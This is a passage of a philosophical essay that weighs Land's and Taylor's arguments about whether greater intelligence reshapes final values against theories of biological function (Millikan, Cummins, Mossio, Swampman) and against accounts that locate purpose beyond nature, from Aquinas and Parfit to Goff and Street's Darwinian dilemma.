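which is true when *p* is below 0.16. At 5% he should take it and at 30% he should refuse, and he contradicts himself in neither case. His real difficulty is that he has very little idea what *p* is.

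Land would object that Gandhi calculated the −200 using the values of his less intelligent self, and that the cleverer Gandhi might see that those values were mistaken. But this assumes that greater intelligence makes people better judges of ends as well as means, which Hume and Bostrom don't accept. It may be true, but then there must be something about ends for the cleverer Gandhi to discover. Since Land has ruled out purposes beyond nature, he needs to explain what in nature that would be. Without such an explanation, the suggestion that anybody who thinks about the matter has already taken his side leaves critics no way to object. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), Reza Negarestani treats this kind of immunity to reasons as grounds for abandoning politeness.

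A commenter on Taylor's review made the simpler objection that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to overturn his values. He could also first try to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of thinking tend to reach sound conclusions in philosophy. Taylor replied that the pill isn't meant to be realistic. On her reading, the lesson is that people who think hard about such things will in practice change their values, so the careful route has the same effect as the pill. She agreed, though, that Land was overconfident. The commenter wasn't convinced, because some people think hard about ethics, decide that there are no moral facts, and conclude that they may as well keep the values they have.

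The objection succeeds against the charge of self-contradiction. All the commenter's alternatives involve thinking, so someone who refuses the pill hasn't refused to think. Taylor's reply is also less damaging to Gandhi than it looks. Unlike the pill, a gradual change in his values would let him examine each step, compare it with what he used to believe, and turn back if something seems to have gone wrong. Callard's music student can similarly check whether she really hears more than she did a month ago.

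One of Land's defenders compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. Curiosity and the wish for more intelligence seem to increase in that order. He added that we should be glad our early ancestors didn't hold back because they couldn't have understood or shared our values. The comparison is suggestive, but the animals in it all come from one evolutionary history, in which brains and curiosity may have grown together because each made the other more useful. A machine needn't have that history. Our being glad also proves very little, since a Gandhi made violent by a pill would be glad that he had taken it.

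The essay ends with a compressed version of the argument, in which Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, stands for intelligence without restraints: "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia. Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." This version is more attractive, but it has the same gap between the origin claim and the exhaustion claim. Everyone who wants to hear a concert has to go through the doors of the hall, but that doesn't mean they really want the doors.

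### Taylor's middle position

If Land's argument fails, it doesn't follow that intelligence and values are independent. The strong orthogonality thesis says they are independent, like two lines at right angles. Land calls his own view diagonal, and Taylor states a version of it on which final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. In 2024 Taylor proposed the *obliqueness thesis*, which says that both views are false. She argues that we can't neatly divide a mind into beliefs, which improve as it gets cleverer, and values, which stay the same. Much of what we call an agent's values will shift as it learns to think better, but the shift needn't lead every agent to the same values.

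She rejects full convergence because even the standard theories of perfect rationality don't determine which outcomes an agent should prefer, only that its preferences should fit together. They also give rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but those rules can't settle what to believe about questions that no evidence could bear on. Two perfectly rational agents with all the evidence might therefore still want different things. This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence alone determines goals, though Land could answer that he is talking about minds that have to survive in the world.

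Taylor's case against strong orthogonality starts from the premise that perfect rationality in a complicated world takes more computation than any agent has. Less intelligent agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a man prefers a flat in the north of the city to one in the centre, the centre to the south, and the south to the north. If he will pay £100 for each move he prefers, three moves will bring him back to where he started, £300 poorer. A cleverer man would notice and change at least one preference. So some combinations of intelligence and preference are unstable.

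This affects only the form of an agent's values, since a machine could value paperclips with perfect consistency. The man with the flats also shows why Taylor's word is a good one. His intelligence pushes him to change what he wants, because he has to give up one of his preferences, but logic doesn't determine which one.

A further argument concerns the boundary between beliefs and values. Suppose two stallholders must each choose between stocking umbrellas and sunglasses. One thinks there is an even chance of rain, and values selling umbrellas on a wet day at 10 and sunglasses on a dry day at 8. Umbrellas are worth ½ × 10 = 5 to her and sunglasses ½ × 8 = 4. The other puts the chance of rain at ⅔ but cares half as much about what happens on wet days. For him, umbrellas are worth ⅔ × 5, or about 3.3, and sunglasses ⅓ × 8, or about 2.7. Both stock umbrellas, and they would make the same choice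 whatever goods were on offer, because his greater confidence in rain exactly offsets his lower concern for wet days.

In general, if we multiply the odds of some situations by a number and divide the value of what happens in them by the same number, the agent will behave the same. Here the odds of rain double, from 1:1 to 2:1, and what happens on wet days counts for half as much. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, as everyone accepts, it would be surprising if values didn't. She rightly regards this as weaker than her argument from limited rationality, because it shows only that we can't separate beliefs from values by watching what someone chooses, and there might still be a difference inside the head.

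Her argument from changing *ontologies*, or pictures of what the world contains, bears most directly on where final values come from. People can only want things in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change what they think exists. Suppose a grandmother wants her grandson to live. When she learns that his body replaces much of its matter over the years, she can easily restate her wish in the new terms. Then he falls ill, and someone offers to copy his brain exactly onto a computer. Her love for him doesn't settle whether he would survive this, because it formed around a boy who was always in one place at a time.

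Researchers, including some at MIRI, have looked for a general method of carrying old values over into a new picture of the world. Taylor finds their solutions unsatisfactory, though she says a good one would change her mind. She thinks the same problem arises for paperclips, which are a natural thing to care about for a mind of roughly human intelligence but would be an awkward category for one that thought in terms of fundamental physics.

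The awkwardness Taylor describes may be too slight to support her conclusion. Physicists who work on quantum fields still know what lunch is and still want it. A superintelligence could presumably keep track of bent wire with little extra effort, and Taylor, who admits that her arguments aren't mathematically rigorous, doesn't estimate how much effort it would take. She therefore raises a serious doubt about the strong thesis, that no goal brings any extra difficulty, but a much weaker one about the weak thesis, that some possible agent could have almost any goal. Her argument is strongest in the grandmother example, where the new knowledge leaves several ways to continue and the old value doesn't determine which to take.

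Suppose the grandmother thinks about it for a month and decides that the copy would be her grandson. She now cares, for its own sake, about the survival of something she could not have cared about before. She has made an old end more definite in a situation it wasn't formed to handle. Richardson's diner does something similar when she turns a vague wish for something light into a desire for the salad. Making an end more definite is therefore a natural source of final values that the origin claim leaves out, since the grandmother's new concern neither came from outside nature nor is a means that became an end.

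## The view that purposes are products of natural processes

Land assumed that nature contains purposes and argued about which of them are real. Philosophers of biology start with a more basic claim, that the heart is for pumping blood. If nobody designed the heart, it isn't obvious what makes this claim true. The heart also makes a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but hardly anyone thinks that making this sound is what the heart is for.

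A good explanation of the difference would show that nature can contain purposes without a designer or a conscious aim. By itself, it wouldn't explain much about human ends, because a heart has a purpose but doesn't value anything.

### Purpose without a designer

In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world and its creatures on the model of eternal Forms. Aristotle placed a creature's purpose within the creature itself. An acorn grows because of a principle of change within it, and the goal of that growth is the full-grown oak, although the acorn has no plan. Of the two views, only Plato's requires a mind behind nature, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) notes that people often conflate them.

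Immanuel Kant thought we can't help judging organisms as if they had purposes. A tree grows the leaves that feed it, so it seems to be both the means and the end of its own growth, unlike a watch, whose parts don't make one another. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant attributed this appearance to the limits of our minds, which can't explain organisms by mechanism alone, and he did not conclude that the tree really has a purpose.

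Darwin then explained how living things could come to look designed without a designer. His contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed purpose from biology or rescued it, and he went on writing about "final causes". In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for goal-directed behaviour, so that biologists could discuss it without bringing back Aristotle's final causes.

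Pittendrigh took his idea from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. A person sweats when her blood gets too warm and shivers when it gets too cold, so her temperature stays near 37 degrees. Feedback explains how her body does this, and natural selection explains why bodies have this kind of feedback.

But feedback is a poor test of purpose, because a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whenever somebody pushes it, without trying to get there. Most philosophers have since looked for a definition of *function* that explains something, excludes lucky accidents such as noses holding up glasses, and allows for malfunction.

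### The effect that selection favoured

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a result of their being there. The thumping sound is also a result, but it isn't why hearts are there, so on Wright's account it isn't their function.

Wright meant his definition to cover artefacts as well as organs, but Christopher Boorse found counterexamples. In one, a hose leaks gas that knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas comes from the leak. Wright's definition therefore implies that the leak has the function of releasing gas, which seems wrong.

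The *selected-effects* account avoids this by specifying the kind of history a function needs. Ruth Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), gives a rough version of her definition, which takes two chapters of an earlier book to state in full. In the basic case, a thing has the "proper function" of doing F if:

1. it is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things;
2. some of those earlier things did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them; and
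3. it exists because they did F.

A person's heart meets all three conditions. It comes from genes that also built her ancestors' hearts, those hearts pumped blood because of the way they were made, and the pumping kept her ancestors alive long enough to have children. The leak doesn't meet the first condition, because it isn't a copy of earlier leaks.

This account allows for malfunction because a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did. If a baby's heart has a hole in it and can't pump properly, it still descends from hearts that pumped, so pumping is still its function, and it performs that function badly.

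Millikan adds a second kind of function, which she calls "derived", to cover things that are new. Suppose an immune system makes an antibody against a virus that none of the person's ancestors ever met. No earlier antibody of that exact type helped anyone survive. But the immune system has the function of making antibodies that fit whatever has entered the body, and the new antibody gets its function from that. Millikan notes that a thing with a derived function may be unable to perform it, since whatever produced it may have been working in bad conditions.

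A trait's function can also change. Feathers may have spread at first because they helped in courtship, then because they provided warmth, and later because they were good for flying. Several philosophers therefore define a trait's function by recent selection instead of its first appearance. So even people who define purpose by history can accept that a trait's purpose has changed. This is a difficulty for Land, whose argument depends on a value's origin determining its present purpose.

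A common objection to Millikan's theory is that William Harvey knew what the heart does in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not of what people have in mind when they talk about them, just as a chemist can explain what water is to people who have drunk it all their lives.

### The part it plays in a system

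Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), argues that we shouldn't explain why an organ exists by what it does. His example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny bladder in some single-celled creatures. In fresh water, which keeps seeping into the creature, the vacuole pumps the water out and stops the creature from bursting. Relatives that live in the sea also have the vacuole, even though water tends to seep out of them. Cummins infers that creatures have vacuoles because their genes specify them, whatever the vacuoles are good for. He holds that natural selection can eliminate a bad genetic plan but can't change the plan itself.

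He is right about any single creature, but over many generations selection does more than remove failures. A heart evolves through a long series of mutations, and each improvement that spreads leaves more animals in which the next one might occur. If early hearts hadn't pumped, there would probably be no animals with complicated hearts today. Karen Neander calls this the creative role of selection, while Elliott Sober treats selection as only a filter.

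Cummins says that functions explain how a system manages to do something. His definition, with the letters kept, is roughly this:

> *x* has the function of φ-ing in system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* can ψ, if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains how *s* can ψ partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ.

For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, ψ-ing is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body, and φ-ing is pumping. The heart's ability to pump is part of the explanation of how the system carries these things. Cummins compares this to an assembly line, where each worker's function is whatever he does that helps explain how the line makes its product.

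The heart's thump is harder to exclude as a function on this *systemic* account. The circulatory system makes a noise, and the heart's beating explains why the noise throbs, so perhaps the heart has the function of throbbing. Cummins answers that this analysis is hardly worth giving because it explains one noise by another, whereas a good analysis shows how simple parts organised in the right way do something much more sophisticated. He admits that this is a matter of degree, and that there is no sharp line between things with functions and things without.

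An advantage of the account is that a function needn't be good for anything further. If pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, flying might waste their energy, but Cummins thinks we would still say that their wings are for flying. For the same reason, we can assign functions to the parts of a disease. The blood vessels that feed a tumour help explain how it grows, so they have a function relative to that analysis, although the patient would be better off without them.

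Malfunction is hard to fit into Cummins's analysis. A heart that can't pump fails his condition that *x* can φ, so it lacks the function of pumping. Cummins accepts this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a cardiologist's patients have something wrong with them. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that an analysis like Cummins's can account for dysfunction after all.

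### Keeping the system going

A candle flame keeps itself going by staying hot enough to burn, vaporising the wax, and drawing in fresh air. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) base functions on this kind of loop, which they call "closure". A loop alone isn't enough for functions, because everything in the flame contributes to the same single pattern. The parts of a living cell make different contributions. For example, the membrane holds the right chemicals in, and DNA serves as a template for replacing worn-out proteins.

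They say that a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if:

- **C1:** T helps to maintain the organisation of S;
- **C2:** that organisation produces and maintains T, by exerting some constraint on it; and
- **C3:** S is differentiated, meaning that it makes various structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets C1 because it pumps the blood that carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them. It meets C2 because the rest of the body grows the heart and supplies it with oxygen. It meets C3 because the body also makes other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. Oxygen meets C1 because the body needs it, but it doesn't meet C2 because the body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen *useful* and reserve "function" for things the system itself produces.

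On this *organisational* account, a dysfunctional trait meets C2 and C3 but fails C1. The body still maintains a failing heart for as long as it can, but the heart no longer does its share in maintaining the body. Many harmless effects, such as the faint warmth of an earlobe, also fail C1, so the account must also say what a trait ought to do. To settle this, Mossio and colleagues look to the class of systems the individual belongs to and the ways members of that class can maintain themselves. Human beings can't live without circulation, but they can live without sight if they find other ways of getting about and getting food.

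Applying these conditions doesn't require knowing the heart's ancestry. The organisational and selected-effects accounts therefore disagree about an organ that was once useful and now does nothing. Millikan would say that it still has its old function, unless she limits the history to recent selection, while Mossio and colleagues would say that it had a function but has lost it.

Reproduction is the most serious difficulty for the account. Some salmon die after breeding, so their sex organs hardly help to maintain the fish. Mossio and colleagues reply that each fish belongs to a larger system of successive generations, which the sex organs do maintain. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) extends the account in this way. But a theory that explains a trait by looking across several generations starts to look like a theory about the trait's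 history, and Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez have argued that the extended account turns into Wright's.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. Davidson used the story to discuss thought and meaning, and held that Swampman can't recognise the friends because he has never met them. The story is also a good test for theories of function, because Swampman has a working heart with no history.

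| | Selected effects | Systemic | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why an ordinary heart is for pumping** | Earlier hearts pumped, and it exists because they did | Its pumping helps to explain how blood carries things round the body | Its pumping maintains the body that maintains it |
| **A heart that can't pump** | Malfunctions | Lacks the function | Malfunctions |
| **Swampman's heart** | Has no function | Is for pumping | Is for pumping once the body maintains it |

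On the selected-effects account, Swampman's heart isn't for anything. It resembles Davidson's heart by chance and isn't a copy of it, because Davidson's heart played no part in producing it. It can't malfunction either. Even if the lightning had left a large hole in it and Swampman had died as a result, on this account nothing would have been wrong with the heart.

A defender can accept this result, though it sounds absurd, because biologists study creatures that have ancestors, and a theory that works for all of those may have odd implications for a man made by lightning. Cummins's account avoids this problem, since the man's heart pumps and the pumping explains his circulation.

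On the organisational account, Swampman's heart has no function in the first instant. Lightning made it, so his body has neither produced nor maintained it, and C2 fails. Within a few beats, the heart muscle is living on oxygen that the body has supplied. Mossio and colleagues accept that a trait can have a function without a history of selection, so they should grant that the heart has one almost at once.

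Suppose Swampman wants a cup of coffee. He finds the tin empty, walks to a shop, and is annoyed to find it shut. The same kind of flexible planning and regret helped distinguish a miser who loves money from one who hoards out of habit. Davidson would deny that Swampman wants anything yet. If Davidson is wrong, and Swampman does want coffee for its own sake, then an agent can have a final value even though nothing in it has a selected function. Land could fairly reply that nature hasn't produced any Swampmen, so the story doesn't refute his claim about origins. But it does suggest that an agent's values depend on what the agent is like now, and that its history explains how it came to be that way.

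### Land on camouflage

Land describes teleonomy as "mechanism camouflaged as teleology" in a blog post that Taylor summarises in a review of Land's collected posts. Land sees it as a way for biologists to talk about things that look purposeful without admitting that purpose is real. But he says camouflage suggests an intention, as when an animal hides from a predator, and an intention looks like a purpose again. He also thinks real teleology would have to explain the past by the future, at least to some extent, whereas science explains later events by earlier ones. Taylor, too, finds the position in biology unsatisfying.

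The example of camouflage doesn't help Land much. A stick insect looks like a twig because birds ate fewer of its ancestors that looked like twigs. The insect intends nothing, and the explanation cites only past causes. When we say that it has this shape *in order to* escape birds, we seem to refer to a future escape, but on the selected-effects account we are referring to past escapes. Land may reply that this isn't real teleology, but then he needs to say what else the basic drives have that makes them real purposes.

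On the accounts of function, there also seem to be many more natural purposes than Land allows. The salmon's sex organs have a function on Millikan's account, and performing it kills the salmon. It is hard to describe this function as self-preservation, efficiency or the gathering of resources. Land could say it preserves the salmon's genes, but the basic drives are things an agent needs for its goals, and genes have no goals.

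Some researchers have recently looked for purpose outside the organism. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argued in 2024 that goal-directed things behave as they do because larger "fields" guide them without fixing every move. In an embryo, for instance, chemical gradients steer the cells within them. The theory also covers non-living things, and in 2025 García-Valdecasas objected that it is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology. The February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this objection with a standard complaint about Cummins. Justin Garson raises a version of it against organisational theories, arguing that many simple, apparently lifeless systems also have the loops those theories require. As a theory counts more natural systems as purposeful, the purposes it describes have less in common with people's reasons for acting.

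### What a drive is for and what its owner wants

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that organisms *execute adaptations* rather than try to maximise their fitness. Animals act on hunger, fear, lust and affection, which promoted reproduction in the conditions their ancestors lived in. They don't work out what would spread their genes, and for nearly all of history no creature knew that genes existed.

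If men aimed to spread their genes, sperm banks could charge donors instead of paying them. Contraception is the standard example because it separates the desire for sex from reproduction, the effect that explains the desire. This separation doesn't depend on ignorance, since a woman who takes the pill may know a great deal about evolution and be no more tempted to stop. Land used contraception as evidence that evolution couldn't control the minds it made.

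Adoption shows that what people want can differ from the reason the want evolved. Parental affection presumably spread because parents who had it raised more of their own children. A couple who adopt a baby may feel the same affection and lose as much sleep without passing on any of their genes to the child. It would be strange to tell them that they really want a genetic descendant.

A woman may have no doubt about what she wants when she feels sexual desire, but the three accounts of function differ on what the desire is for. On the selected-effects account, it is probably for reproduction. On the systemic account, its function depends on what we are trying to explain, so it might have one function in an analysis of how people conceive and another in an analysis of how couples stay together. On the organisational account, it may have no function for the individual, only for the succession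 of generations.

A naturalist can connect desire more closely to function by following Millikan and others, who use functions to explain what thoughts and desires are about. Roughly, a desire for coffee is a state whose function is to help its owner get coffee. The idea is promising, though it has trouble with Swampman. But it doesn't imply that every desire is secretly a desire to spread genes. The system that produces desires may exist because it helped our ancestors reproduce, while each desire it produces has a more specific function, such as getting coffee. Similarly, the antibody's function is to bind to one virus, even though the immune system exists because it kept people alive.

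Even a correct theory of what people want wouldn't establish what they have reason to want. Mossio and colleagues say that a living system "must" behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and they take this to provide a natural norm. But the "must" is conditional on the system's survival. A cholera bacterium must do various things to survive, and some of its parts may malfunction, but this gives a doctor no reason to repair them. The bacterium has no reason to care about them either, since it can't care about anything. "This is worth doing" follows from "this keeps the system going" only if we assume that it is good for the system to keep going. For most people that is true most of the time, but the theory of function doesn't establish it.

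Knowing what a drive is for can still be useful to the person who has it. Suppose a husband learns that jealousy spread because it kept rivals away. He might become less inclined to treat his jealousy as evidence that his wife is deceiving him, since a feeling with that function would often arise when nothing was wrong. This doesn't settle whether he should read her letters, but he can then ask whether he has any better evidence, and whether he wants to be the sort of husband who checks.

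## The view that purposes have a source beyond nature

A theory of function can explain what the parts of a cholera bacterium are for, but not why anything is worth doing. Many people therefore look outside nature for an answer. Theists look to God. Some secular philosophers look to truths about goodness that no science describes, and a few suspect that the universe itself has an aim. Land thinks nobody has any prospect of finding purposes outside nature.

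### Aquinas and the archer

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave five arguments for God's existence. The last of them, the Fifth Way, starts from purposes in nature. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, sets out its premises, which come to roughly this:

1. Natural bodies that lack intelligence act for ends. We can tell because they always or usually act in the same way and tend to get the best result, which chance wouldn't explain.
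2. Something without intelligence tends towards an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
3. So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

The arrow is a slightly misleading example, because it has no tendency of its own to hit the target. Aquinas thinks an oak produces acorns because of its own nature, and that God gave it that nature. By "best" he means what suits a thing of that kind. Human beings aren't the fastest animals, but their feet are good enough for walking.

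Some Greek thinkers explained everything by what things are made of. Aquinas thought this was like supposing that timber could arrange itself into a ship. His better argument is about heat. Heat by its nature breaks things down, which does good only up to a certain point, and nothing in the heat explains why it so often stops there. For living things, however, natural selection now explains this without a director.

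Darwin's theory is a weaker objection to Aquinas's argument if Aquinas meant all natural bodies, including falling stones, as Weigel thinks he probably did. Natural selection works only because chemicals and gravity behave the same way from one generation to the next, so it can't explain that regularity. The Thomistic Institute's *What is God's Role in Ordering the Physical World?* defends Aquinas along these lines, arguing that his view seems naive only because we take the natural order for granted. But a stone at the bottom of a hill hasn't obviously achieved anything good, so the wider reading leaves Aquinas with much less evidence that natural bodies achieve good results. We may still want to know why there are laws of nature, but an aim is only one possible explanation.

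Weigel also points out a gap at the end of the argument, since each natural thing could have a director without all of them having the same one. Elsewhere Aquinas argues that things with such different natures would never form a single order unless one governor arranged them.

The argument is about things that don't know their ends. In *Of The Government Of Things In General*, Aquinas distinguishes the arrow from rational creatures, such as people, who move themselves towards an end they understand. He also thinks that ends form a hierarchy, in which the eye is for seeing, the lungs serve the heart, plants and animals serve human beings, and a human being exists for the enjoyment of God. On this view, a cook who wants to make a good soup has a purpose of her own and also an end she didn't choose.

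### God's design today

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga defends a modern relative of this view in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He thinks we can't make sense of an organ working properly unless somebody designed it, and he attacks accounts that rely on selection instead. In a simplified version of one of his examples, a dictator's scientists give some members of a group a mutation that makes seeing painful and nearly useless. The dictator's men then kill everyone in the group who lacks it. After a few generations, people in the group have these bad eyes because the mutation kept their ancestors alive. A selection theory seems to imply that the eyes are working as they should, which Plantinga finds absurd.

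A defender of selection could answer that the bad eyesight now works like a stick insect's shape, by protecting its owners from killers, and that a trait can have a function and still be a misfortune. This seems right, and it applies to designed functions too. A thumbscrew has a designer and a purpose, but it would be better if nobody used it. A theist who wants God's purposes to give us reasons therefore has to say something about what God is like, not only that God made us.

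### Truths about what is worth pursuing

Secular realists think that some things are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them, and that this truth is not a fact about God or nature. Moore argued for this by examining attempts to define "good". Suppose somebody says that "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good, whereas it would be silly to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from any natural property.

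Moore's open question argument doesn't quite show that goodness is not a natural property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Naturalists about value think goodness may likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though "good" doesn't mean the same thing as the term for that property.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues for realism from an example rather than from definitions. Suppose a man will be in agony next week unless he takes a pill today. He knows all the facts, has thought about them carefully, and has no desire to avoid the agony, which won't interfere with anything else he wants. A Humean seems forced to say that he has no reason to take the pill. Parfit thinks he obviously has one, because of what agony is like. A Humean might reply that a sensation is agony partly because the person feeling it desperately wants it to stop. But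 the man doesn't have that desire yet, so the Humean still has to explain why a desire he will have next week gives him a reason today.

David Enoch's "Robust Realism", as Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, holds that there are objective normative truths which we can't reduce to truths of any other kind. As Worsnip describes Enoch's argument, we are justified in believing in things that our best explanations can't do without, such as electrons, and we are justified in the same way in believing in normative truths, because we can't deliberate without them. A woman choosing between law and music is trying to find out which she should pick, not to predict which she will, and this makes sense only if there is an answer to find.

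Enoch challenges his critics to say why explanation should justify belief when deliberation doesn't. One answer is that many experiments would probably have come out differently if there were no electrons, but the woman might deliberate in just the same way if there were no independent truth about whether to study law. A nervous climber may also be unable to go on without believing that his rope will hold, but his need for that belief is not evidence that it is true.

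Some realists try to make their view less extravagant by saying that these truths don't add anything to what exists. Parfit held such a view, and so does T. M. Scanlon. In *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, McPherson (2010) argues that Scanlon's version can't escape the burden of explanation so easily.

### Purpose inside a larger nature

Thomas Nagel, an atheist and a realist about value, would rather expand our idea of nature than look beyond it. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that physical laws and natural selection can't fully explain consciousness, reasoning or our ability to recognise what is good. He suggests that there may also be teleological laws, which make some events more likely because of what they lead to.

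Suppose that, by the ordinary laws of physics, two chemical reactions are equally likely in some early pool of water, and only one is a step towards life. A teleological law might make that reaction happen six times in ten. The tendency towards life and mind would be part of how nature works, as gravity is, and nobody would have planned it.

Nagel therefore disputes what the word "natural" covers, so Land can't dismiss him for looking outside nature. Land said that real teleology would have to explain earlier events by later ones, and Nagel's laws would do something close to that. But evidence for these laws is lacking. Nagel doesn't propose a particular law or say where to look for the extra one time in ten, and his case rests mostly on the failure of other explanations. Even if those explanations have failed so far, biologists and neuroscientists may still find better ones without adding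 purposes to nature.

Philip Goff offers more specific evidence in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), citing the *fine-tuning* of physics for life. One standard example is a number, about 0.007, that measures how strongly atomic nuclei hold together. If it had been 0.006, there would have been hardly anything but hydrogen. If it had been 0.008, almost no hydrogen would have been left to make water. Several other numbers seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life. Goff thinks this is too unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the universe probably has these numbers because they make valuable things possible.

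He doesn't think that an all-powerful and loving God chose them, because such a God wouldn't have allowed so much suffering. He considers a designer with limited powers, laws like Nagel's, and the idea that the universe is itself a conscious mind.

Many physicists prefer the hypothesis that there are a vast number of universes with different physical constants, so that some were bound to suit life. Goff thinks this reasoning commits a fallacy, though that is still disputed. If the first person you see in a casino is having an amazing run of luck, you shouldn't infer that the casino is full, because other players don't make this one any luckier. His opponents reply that we could only have found ourselves in a universe that suits life. Similarly, if the doorman had let you into the casino only when somebody was winning, seeing a win would be some evidence of a crowd.

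A cosmic aim of this kind would also be very general. If the universe exists for the sake of intelligent life, the widower still can't work out from that whether to keep his pigeons. Goff accepts that people can live meaningful lives without any cosmic purpose, but thinks our lives could mean more if they contributed to one.

### What Land is in a position to know

Pollack finds the origin claim plausible and accepts that there may be nothing to find outside nature. But in *Of Machines and Monkeys* he argues that Land can only believe there is nothing there, not know it. In his view, Land ends the hierarchy of purposes where our present understanding of nature ends, and so leaves out the part that whole civilisations lived by.

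This is a fair reply to Land's appeal to scientific integrity. Someone who searches a beach with a metal detector and finds no wood hasn't learned that there isn't any. If scientific methods exclude purposes, their failure to find one is equally weak evidence that none exists. But this doesn't show that the search will succeed, and Land could still make the weaker claim that people have searched for thousands of years without agreeing on what they found. He would then have to answer the arguments for purposes from outside nature one at a time.

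Pollack argues that if nature is all there is, we must accept that there is no higher purpose, so we are free to choose whatever goals we like, for any reason. He calls this the "black pill". Anyone who wants something less subjective must put something that really transcends nature at the top of the hierarchy, and Pollack can't see what this could be except God.

The first half exaggerates our freedom. Even if there is no outside standard to forbid a goal, people can't adopt goals at will. Pollack says he might choose healthy and happy societies, mastery of himself, and love of his neighbour. He presumably didn't pick these at random. He already cares about them, and he ends by saying that, either way, he is "with the monkeys".

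The second half leaves out the secular realists. If Parfit is right about the man and the pill, a person can be wrong about what to pursue even though no God has decided the matter. Pollack could correctly reply that a truth isn't a purpose, and that Parfit hasn't told us what we are here for. But Pollack wanted something that would make some goals better than others whatever we happened to like, and a truth about agony would do that. To rule this out, he needs an argument that such truths can't exist without God.

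The religious history of secular ethics isn't enough to show that purposes have a source beyond nature. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 8.4* describes an argument from this history, in which utilitarianism began with Christian writers such as Hutcheson and Paley, and Bentham cut himself off from its roots. Perhaps he did, but even if benevolence had religious origins in England, it could still be worth having for reasons that don't mention God. A more serious problem for secular realists is explaining how anybody could know the truths they believe in.

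### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain why our values would match the truth. By realists, Street means people who think that some truths about value hold independently of all our desires, approvals and judgements about value, including those we would have after reflection. In outline, the argument goes like this:

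1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. Either this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or it has some relation.
3. If it has none, then our values could match the truths only by an enormous coincidence, and most of them are probably mistaken.
4. If it has some relation, then selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths.
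5. But science gives us a better explanation of why selection favoured the values it did, and that explanation doesn't mention such truths.
6. So realists must accept either a far-fetched scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

For the first step, Street points to values found in nearly every culture. People think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to feel something similar. Creatures with the opposite tendencies, such as attacking their young or walking off cliffs, would have left few descendants.

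Street claims that we inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than whole moral beliefs, and that these tendencies then influence what we come to believe. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill children who weren't their own, and women might not have held it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably have been different too. Street admits that this is speculative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* warns that explanations of morality presented as scientific often depend on controversial philosophical assumptions. But the first step needs only a rough version of the story, and it is hard to believe that selection had little effect on how parents feel about their children.

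Street compares the first option, on which there is no relation, to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. You might arrive, but only by luck. One reply is that reflection corrects our course as a compass would. Street answers that when we reflect on a value, we test it against our other values. If selection has pushed all of them off course, we are only testing bad values against other bad ones.

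Realists who choose the second option can borrow Parfit's suggestion that human beings perhaps evolved to respond to reasons, as cheetahs evolved to be fast. Street calls this the *tracking account* and compares it with the *adaptive link account*, on which values helped our ancestors simply by getting them to do useful things. Suppose one mother thinks she ought to feed her baby and another doesn't. The first baby is more likely to live, and we can explain why without adding that the first mother had noticed a truth.

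It is also unclear how noticing a non-natural truth would have helped our ancestors. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a non-natural truth cannot physically harm it. Many truths are useless to an animal, such as which very low-frequency radio waves are passing through it, and detecting them would waste energy. The tracking account also has trouble with values we now reject. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than their own group. That tendency probably helped our ancestors, but few realists would say it helped because outsiders really matter less.

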